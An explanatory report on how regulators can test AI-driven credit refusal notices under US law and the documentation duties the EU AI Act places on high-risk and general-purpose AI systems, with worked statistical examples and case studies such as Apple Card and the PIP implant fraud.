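The checklist suits a loan officer or a simple scorecard better than a model with hundreds of inputs. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for refusing someone, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence.

An endnote discussed software that explains a model's decisions after the fact. The Bureau wrote that these explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The endnote came closer than anything else in the circulars to requiring a test of whether the reasons are true.

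The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) addressed the checklist of reasons for refusing credit. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the rule, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The circular cites a 2008 federal complaint alleging that the card company CompuCredit reduced limits for customers who used pawn shops and nightclubs, among other places.

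### What still stands in late 2026

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a batch of guidance documents that NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, put at 67. The Bureau explained in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduces the burden on firms. It added that it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody should have been relying on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars in June 2026.

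The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons isn't among these changes, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* shows that the sample forms were still in the regulation in late August.

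| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ECOA's duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| Regulation B's notice rule and commentary | In force |
| Sample forms and checklist | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 on complex algorithms | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Circular 2023-03 on the checklist | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Regulation B's effects test | Removed July 2026; under challenge in court |

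Most of the circulars' guidance to lenders still applies, because the Bureau was largely quoting its own regulation and commentary. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The main losses are the worked examples and the explicit instruction to validate explanation software. Lenders now have more room to argue that they can give the closest reason on the checklist even if it is not exact, although the instructions to the sample forms still contradict this.

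Enforcement of the duty to give reasons has changed more than the duty itself. The Bureau no longer uses unequal results in its fair-lending supervision and looks instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Banking agencies, states and refused applicants can still act on an inadequate refusal notice. But the advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC's new AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

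The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the July changes on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them. Law360 reported this as the second such case in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Even if both suits fail, lenders will still have to send accurate notices. Those notices may matter more without the effects test, since an accurate one could be the only way an applicant learns that a model lowered their score because of, say, the college they attended.

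### Three ways to test a notice

| Question | Check | What gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the lender send a notice on time? | Presence check: match refusals to letters and dates | Vague or false reasons |
| Are the reasons specific? | Read the letters, and compare their wording with the model's list of inputs | Specific but false reasons |
| Are the reasons true of the model? | Re-performance: change the stated factors and run the model again | True reasons for a bad decision |

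Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and writes to all of them within 30 days. Every letter gives the reason as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which is on the official checklist. If the model in fact refused 1,500 of them mainly because of the college they attended, the letters would pass the first test and probably the second. An examiner could catch the problem only by running the model or by noticing that some of these applicants had never missed a payment.

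For the third test, an examiner needs only black-box access to the model and copies of the letters the lender actually sent.

### Getting reasons out of a score

In a simple points system, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The commentary accepts either the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for everyone who applied.

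This invented score has three factors and a pass mark of 200. More points are better, so an applicant with less debt gets more points for debt.

| | Payment record | Debt | Age of accounts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused applicant | 60 | 70 | 40 | 170 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 95 | 80 | 27 | 202 |
| Average of all applicants | 85 | 115 | 40 | 240 |
| Applicant's shortfall against those who barely passed | 35 | 10 | None | |
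| Applicant's shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 45 | None | |

Under the first version, the main reason is the payment record. People who barely pass this test tend to owe a lot but pay on time, so the applicant's debt looks fairly ordinary next to theirs. Under the second version, the main reason is debt.

The next step is to set each stated reason to its typical value and score the application again. With the payment record of someone who barely passed, the applicant gets 170 + 35 = 205 and is approved. With the average applicant's debt, they get 170 + 45 = 215 and are also approved. Both reasons therefore pass the test, although if a lender gave only one, the reason in its letter would depend on which comparison group it chose. A reason can also fail the test. If the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed but named debt as the reason, raising debt to 80 points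 would bring the total only to 180, and the applicant would still be refused.

Here the lender could solve the problem by listing both factors. That is harder with 300 inputs and room for four reasons, because two defensible methods may produce lists with little in common. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method. This is a loose standard, because the two accepted methods can give different results.

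### Factors that work together

Machine-learning models rarely just add up points for each factor. High debt, for example, may affect the score only for someone who has recently changed jobs. Many explanation tools deal with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result. The tool starts with a typical applicant and switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, or a sample of them, and averages the changes for each factor.

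Two invented models each have a pass mark of 200 and give a typical applicant 220 points. Model A takes away 40 points from people who have both high debt and a new job. Model B takes away 40 points from people who have either or both.

| Applicant with high debt and a new job | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 180, refused | 180, refused |
| Shapley value of debt | −20 | −20 |
| Shapley value of new job | −20 | −20 |
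| Score with typical debt | 220, approved | 180, refused |
| Score with typical job history | 220, approved | 180, refused |
| Score with both typical | 220, approved | 220, approved |

In Model A, debt accounts for all 40 points if the tool switches it second and none if it switches it first. In Model B, debt accounts for all 40 points if switched first and none if switched second. The average is 20 points in both models, so the two applicants would get identical letters. But the Model A applicant could get the loan by fixing either problem, while the Model B applicant would still be refused after paying off only the debt.

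An examiner should therefore change the stated reasons together as well as separately. It also helps to compare the result with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs. Suppose that replacing the four stated reasons with typical values reverses 150 of 200 refusals, and replacing four random inputs reverses 12. The letters would then contain real information about the model, but they would contain almost none if the first figure were 15. The 50 refusals that weren't reversed aren't necessarily a fault, because a model with hundreds of inputs can refuse someone for many small reasons. The examiner also has to watch for impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with a 25-year-old credit card, since the model's response to them may mean nothing.

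### How well commercial tools do

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, tested tools for identifying what drove a refusal with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, and the researchers also tested open-source methods. They used credit bureau data and underwriting models ranging from a simple logistic regression to complex machine learning. To check whether a tool had correctly identified what drove a refusal, they changed the features it named and compared the effect on the model's prediction with the effect of changing randomly chosen features.

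Some tools reliably found features that mattered, even in complex models. Others were much less reliable, and no tool was best at every task. Different tools also named different features for the same model and applicants, though those that did well on the first test agreed more. This is fairly good news for the rule, because a lender with a complex model can often give true reasons. But the lender has to test the tool on its own model to establish that, rather than rely on buying a well-known product. The withdrawn endnote required such a test, and a bank's validation of the model could still include one.

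Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among widely used methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84% had run into it in their daily work, and most had no principled way to choose between the conflicting explanations. A lender facing the same problem could pick the list of reasons that is easiest to defend. Researchers have also shown that a firm can deliberately make an explanation misleading.

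True reasons may not be useful to the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt, Friedler and Ustun, 2025) examined lending models and found that the usual methods of choosing reasons can pick out features that the applicant can't change, or whose change wouldn't lead to approval. It proposes ranking features by the chance that changing them would get the person approved. This would serve the educational aim of the notices well, but it could conflict with the regulation, because lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal even if the applicant can't change them.

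European law has moved towards a test similar to the replacement test above. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The judges suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. SmarterArticles also describes a 2026 paper by three researchers in Germany, which showed that popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. For example, a lender may truthfully report that its model relied on a debt that the applicant had in fact repaid.

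### Apple Card and Earnest

Two state investigations examined more than the letters. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

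The department analysed the underwriting data of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, interviewed witnesses and read the bank's policies. It found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit profiles generally got similar results. For the people who had complained, the bank could cite differences in credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. Many had assumed that spouses who share their finances would get the same terms, but the bank assessed each person separately. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

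This outcome test settled whether the lender treated women worse in general, which a handful of couples' cases or accurate notices couldn't show. But comparing people with similar credit profiles won't reveal unfairness in how they came to have those profiles, for example if a wife's name was never on the family's loans.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, which did not admit wrongdoing. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that a separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair results and had sent notices that didn't give accurate, specific reasons.

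Most of these alleged faults are visible in a lender's records. An investigator can find an automatic refusal rule in the underwriting policy, discover missing tests by asking for the results, and catch a false notice by comparing the letter with the rule that triggered the refusal. The claim about colleges also needs evidence on outcomes. The public settlement doesn't include an analysis of lending data like New York's, but it requires Earnest to test its models for fairness and report to the state. Massachusetts relied partly on its own consumer protection law, so the loss of the federal effects test wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar case.

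### The case for a few stable reasons

Lenders often argue that a few familiar reasons serve consumers better than an exact account of the model. An applicant can act on "too much debt" but can do very little when told that the ratio of their third-largest card balance to its limit contributed 4.1 points. Exact attributions can also change whenever the lender retrains its model. Someone who applies in March and again in May with the same finances might get two different lists of reasons and reasonably conclude that the lender is making them up.

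The regulation supports part of this view, since its commentary discourages long lists and doesn't require lenders to explain how each factor worked. Lenders also have to group inputs. If a model has 30 measures of card balances, combining them under one heading is more informative than listing four of them.

But the same grouping can hide the reasons that applicants most need to see. "Employment" could cover a short time in a job, which is a conventional reason, or a profession that counts against the applicant in the model. Such labels become riskier as lenders use more unusual data. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies in unfair lending. A lender could reasonably keep stable headings if it can show that changing the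 inputs under a heading changes the decision, and that an ordinary reader could tell from the heading what those inputs are.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant can spot a wrong salary or someone else's bankruptcy without knowing how the model weighed the data, and an examiner can compare the disclosed data with the model's actual inputs. But a customer who receives 300 correct entries still won't know which of them led to the refusal.

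## Technical files for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires companies to describe the whole of an AI system in a technical file before they sell the system for a high-risk use. In most cases, only the company's own staff have to check the file before the sale. Officials may not read it until years later, if at all.

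Under the Act, the company that develops and sells a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. If a software firm sells a credit scoring system to a bank, the firm, as provider, writes the technical file, and the bank, as deployer, gets the instructions for use.

### Which systems are high-risk

AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it is such a product itself. The Act's Annex III also lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes hiring software, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance.

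A provider can decide that its system is exempt even though the use is on the high-risk list, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. It can't do so if the system profiles people. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, which gives authorities a record of these decisions. New York City has no such record for hiring software. But in July 2026 EU legislators removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they can no longer identify weak assessments from the database alone.

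### What the provider must produce

| Duty | Vague wording | Artifact | Clear way to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | "Clear and comprehensive" | A file in nine parts | A part is missing |
| Logs (Article 12) | Traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose | Automatic records of events | The system keeps no logs |
| Instructions (Article 13) | "Sufficiently transparent" | Instructions with prescribed contents | Required contents are missing |
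| Accuracy (Article 15) | An "appropriate" level | Declared accuracy and the metric used | The figure is missing or false |
| Quality management (Article 17) | "Systematic and orderly" | Written policies and procedures on 13 subjects | A subject is missing |

The nine parts of the technical file cover the system's purpose and design, its development and testing, its limits, the choice of performance metrics, risk management, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must explain its main design choices and assumptions, describe where the training data came from, and state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. It must also include test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff, and the dates make the file useful for consistency checks. But the provider doesn't have to include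 enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The Act's rules on logs are looser than its rules on the technical file. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must record the period of use, the database searched, the input behind each match and the people who verified it. The provider of a hiring tool decides for itself which events matter. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years but may delete the logs they hold after six months, unless other law requires longer. An applicant who complains after a year may find that the provider still has the full description of the system but has deleted the record of what it did.

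### Who checks the file

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical file against the Act's requirements, and its development process against the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved to do this work. Providers of AI in products follow the procedure in the law covering that product, which often involves a notified body too. A notified body that doubts the provider's tests must run its own. It can access the training and test data where relevant,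 but can demand the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.

National market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale. For banks and other financial firms, this is normally the existing financial supervisor. These authorities have strong powers on paper:

- Providers must give them full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data.
- They can obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.
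- Under the EU's general law on product checks, they can inspect premises unannounced, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them.

An authority can order a correction solely because a file, declaration or CE mark is missing. A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

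Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter premises and order a company to explain its system and preserve data. The Office also enforces the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

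The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the "Digital Omnibus" amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The Official Journal published the amendments nine days before the duties were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| August 2, 2027 | Every EU country must have a regulatory sandbox, where firms develop and test AI under an authority's supervision |
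| September 2, 2027 | The Commission must have issued guidance and a template for plans to monitor systems after sale |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They also moved AI in machinery to machinery law and told the Commission to create a simplified technical file for small and mid-sized companies. Notified bodies will have to accept the simplified file.

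Existing systems get a generous exemption that covers whole types of system, not just individual copies. If a provider sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and another 500 over the next three years, none of the 501 copies needs a technical file, provided the provider doesn't significantly change the design and sells only to private employers. The exemption protects firms that built systems before they knew the detailed rules, but it also gives providers a reason to launch early and leave a mediocre design unchanged.

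In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the delay leaves the main problem in place. In Raposo's view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and the changes are mostly cosmetic.

### Standards that should supply the pass criteria

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the product does not conform.

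The Commission requested AI standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Its original deadline was April 2025. By autumn 2025 the work was so late that the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decided to skip the final vote on drafts that had passed public consultation. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation would wait for the next version.

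The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management and came out in July 2026. The Commission announced in October that its reference was in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. No other standard appears to have been listed there by early December. The cybersecurity standard went to consultation in May and is due to be published in January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*.

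EN 18286 is a quality management standard. It covers how a company organises its work, so a provider can follow it carefully and still sell an inaccurate system. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore hard to defend. The standard helps examiners ask better questions about Article 17, but gives them no way to decide whether instructions are "sufficiently transparent" or whether 88% accuracy is "appropriate". Even the accuracy standard probably won't set a minimum figure, because the same number could hardly suit both exam marking and emergency dispatch, but it could still do a lot of good by specifying how providers must choose and measure their figures.

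Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are drafted. On November 27, the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Testing whether users understand a system

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, among other subjects. An examiner can check that the instructions cover each subject, but a bank's staff may still misread a score the system produces.

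A direct test would give the system to people like its intended users. Suppose a credit score is unreliable for applicants with less than a year of credit history, and the instructions explain this. The provider recruits 60 loan officers who have never used the system and gives half of them the instructions. Each officer handles 15 past applications with their scores. The score is reliable for ten of the applicants, and the other five have too little credit history. Passing the test requires at least 80% of the officers with instructions to handle the reliable cases correctly, and at least 80% to handle the unreliable ones correctly.

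| | With instructions | Without instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers who used the score properly in at least 8 of 10 reliable cases | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Officers who set the score aside in at least 4 of 5 unreliable cases | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The provider needs both rows, because an officer who ignored every score would get a perfect result on the second. It also needs the group without instructions, because if 24 of those officers had also set the unreliable scores aside, the instructions would have made no difference. In this invented result the system just passes, but with 24 out of 30 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so a cautious examiner would want to test more officers. If the system failed, the provider might do better to hide the score for short histories than to write a longer manual.

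The law doesn't require this or any other test on users, so a provider can include all the required contents without testing them on anyone.

### Re-measuring a declared accuracy

Article 15 gives an authority a much firmer basis for testing, because the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Suppose a provider declares that its system sorts emergency calls by urgency with 92% accuracy. The authority runs the system on 400 recorded calls that experienced dispatchers have already classified. The system gets 352 right, or 88%.

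If the true accuracy is 92%, the standard error of a result from 400 independent cases is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points.

The four-point shortfall is therefore 4 / 1.36 = 2.9 standard errors. The authority expected 32 mistakes and found 48. A system with 92% accuracy would make 48 or more mistakes in only about three tests in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

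The provider still has a good reply if it also measured the 92% on a small sample. If it used 400 calls too, both figures are uncertain and differ by only 1.9 standard errors. That would suggest that the provider declared its figure with too much confidence, but it is weak evidence that the system performs worse than it did in the provider's own test. An authority should therefore ask how many cases a declared figure is based on before it accuses the provider.

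The provider and the authority may also test the system on different mixes of calls. Suppose the system is right on 95% of clear calls and 80% of noisy ones. If a fifth of the provider's test calls were noisy, the provider would measure an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. If 47% of the authority's calls were noisy, the authority would measure 88% for the same system. Both measurements would be correct, and the dispute would be about which mix resembles the calls the system will handle in use.

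Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. Suppose the authority objects whenever a result is more than two standard errors below the declared accuracy of 92%. With 400 calls, it would wrongly object to about 3% of systems whose true accuracy was 92%, but would object to only about a third of those whose true accuracy was 90%. With 2,000 calls, it would object to about 88% of the systems with 90% accuracy.

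A provider could also honestly declare a poor result. If it had declared 88%, re-measurement would have confirmed the figure, and the authority would have had to argue that 88% isn't "appropriate" for emergency calls. Or it could choose a metric that makes the system look better than it is. If 5% of calls are life-threatening and the system labels every call as routine, it is 95% accurate but misses every life-threatening call. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics are suitable, so an examiner who reads the file can catch a misleading metric that re-measurement would miss.

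### What reviewers find in the files

There is little evidence on whether reviewing technical files catches faults. In *TechOps* (2025), Laura Lucaj and colleagues published templates meant to meet the Act's documentation requirements and revised them after feedback from users. The team then filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These examples showed that people can use the templates on real projects, but the study didn't test whether someone reading the completed files would notice a fault in the system.

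Regulatory sandboxes could supply better evidence, because officials work with the provider and may see the system itself. Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for an early sandbox and published compliance guides in December 2025, including one on technical documentation. The guides explain how to prepare the files but don't report how many errors reviewers caught or missed. Under the Act, authorities will write a report on each firm's time in a sandbox, but can publish it only if the firm agrees.

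Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) studied file review in *AIReg-Bench*. Few real technical files are public, so they had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts from the files of fictional systems. The model wrote three excerpts for each combination of eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

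Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts' probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three reviewers per excerpt. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer was consistently harsh and another consistently lenient. An excerpt about risk management for a credit scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A provider's result could therefore depend on who reviewed it.

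The ratings also give a rough upper limit on how many planted breaches the reviewers noticed. Of the 360 ratings, 240 were for excerpts that were supposed to contain a breach. In the whole study, reviewers gave only 141 ratings of 1 or 2, meaning that compliance was unlikely. Even if all 141 went to those excerpts, they would make up only 59% of the 240. Some of the breaches that reviewers appeared to miss may never have existed, because the model may have ignored its instructions or written something only faintly suspicious. But the figure is a reason not to assume that a trained reader will spot a defect in a well-written file.

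Marino and colleagues also had ten language models rate the excerpts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human reviewers, rating all but seven of the 120 excerpts within one point of their median. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini was too generous, rating excerpts above the human median 54% of the time and below it 2% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, its ratings became less lenient but agreed less well with the reviewers' on the other measures. All ten models are now old, and current ones would probably match the reviewers at least as well.

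That would make language models useful for a first reading of thousands of files. But the study measured agreement with people who had seen only the same text. The systems were fictional, so nobody could check whether a description was true, and everyone would have given a false file a high rating if it showed no breach. The excerpts also show that invented files can look plausible. A small, cheap model wrote them, and the reviewers' median rating for plausibility was 4 out of 5.

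### The breast implants that matched their file

A medical device case shows that a file assessed under the EU's conformity system may not match the product sold. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system and design file of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. The file named an approved medical-grade gel, but for most of the 2000s PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

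TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that TÜV Rheinland announced its visits and that staff hid the evidence of the unapproved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

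The file accurately described an implant that PIP had permission to sell, but the company was making a different one. Even a careful reading of the file could not have revealed this. A consistency check comparing purchases of approved gel with the number of implants sold could have, as could a laboratory test of an implant from the production line. The first real warning came when implants ruptured inside patients.

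The judges ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Detection therefore depended on evidence that routine announced visits were unlikely to produce.

In September 2013, the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years, test samples of products, and check that purchases of key materials matched the quantity of finished goods. The 2017 medical device law made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and also required tests of samples.

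These audits will also cover AI that is part of a certified medical device. For biometric systems, the AI Act requires notified bodies to make periodic audits and allows them to run extra tests, but it doesn't require surprise visits. A provider could do the equivalent of swapping the gel by getting one model certified and running another on its servers. This should be easier to detect than industrial silicone. A notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the certified model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. It would also need a list of approved updates, because providers change their software often.

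### Should providers assess themselves?

The PIP case supports testing products more than it supports using outside certifiers, since PIP had a certifier for more than a decade. Supporters of self-assessment can also argue that the provider knows its system best and updates it often, and that a certifier without agreed standards would mostly be selling its own opinion. Outside assessment also costs money. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. That is a small expense for a bank's main credit model but a significant one for a start-up with six products.

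One argument against self-assessment is that providers have an incentive to judge their own files favourably. German banks had a similar incentive, and their default estimates were lower when a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, even though supervisors had approved the models. Under the AI Act, most systems go on sale without any prior approval. A certifier that the provider chooses and pays may be lenient too, but it would at least have to read the file.

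The reliability of self-assessment therefore depends on later checks and penalties. Suppose a country has 500 registered high-risk systems and its authority re-tests ten a year, chosen at random. A system that stays on the market for five years has about a 10% chance of being tested. A provider with a turnover of €10 million could save €200,000 by skipping proper testing. The maximum fine for a false accuracy claim is 3% of turnover, or €300,000, which makes the expected fine about €30,000, so skipping the tests is profitable unless the provider also fears lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw the product. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million and the expected fine could be as much as €3 million.

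The authority could improve these odds without certifying every system. The EU database will list most high-risk systems, so the authority could focus its tests on small providers with ambitious accuracy claims while still choosing some systems at random. It would need staff who can run a model on 400 cases, but several countries were late even in naming their authorities.

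## Documentation of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

An authority can test a high-risk system on the task its provider declares. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no single task, and other companies build products on them that the models' developers may never see. The AI Office therefore enforces separate duties for these models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

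A provider's duties depend largely on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The provider then has two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

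### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The current law, as published in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives providers of general-purpose AI models four duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

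Two annexes list the minimum contents of the documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists those of the technical file, which covers the model's architecture, number of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), training methods, data, compute and energy use, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's *Annex XII* has a shorter list for companies that build on the model, including the model's inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data.

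The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

In July 2025, the EU made this wording more specific with a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, and a compulsory template for the public summary of training content.

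### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a form for the technical documentation. Many fields take a short description, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is much stricter about numbers, and the precision it requires depends on who will read them.

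| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | A range, such as 3 to 6 months | Not included |
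| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

Authorities see these answers only if the AI Office requests them, and it may request only what it strictly needs for its task.

The Form requires less than the law in two places. Under Annex XII, companies building on a model must receive its number of parameters, but the Form gives them only a range. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the Form has no field for them. A provider whose model has no systemic risk can therefore complete every field without reporting any test results.

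There is also a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. A provider that distributes the model as a file can enter a digital fingerprint. A provider that sells access over the internet can enter a web address, which proves very little because the provider can change the model behind it.

### The public summary and the model report

The training summary template is the only one of the three instruments designed for public reading. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, state whether they used licensed data, user data or synthetic data (text or images that another model generated), and identify their web crawlers and the period of collection. They must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each, though small companies can provide a shorter list. A newspaper can compare the stated crawler and dates with its server logs. The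 owner of a website outside the top 10% can't learn from the summary whether the provider used its pages.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a framework for managing four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. They then send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on sale. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

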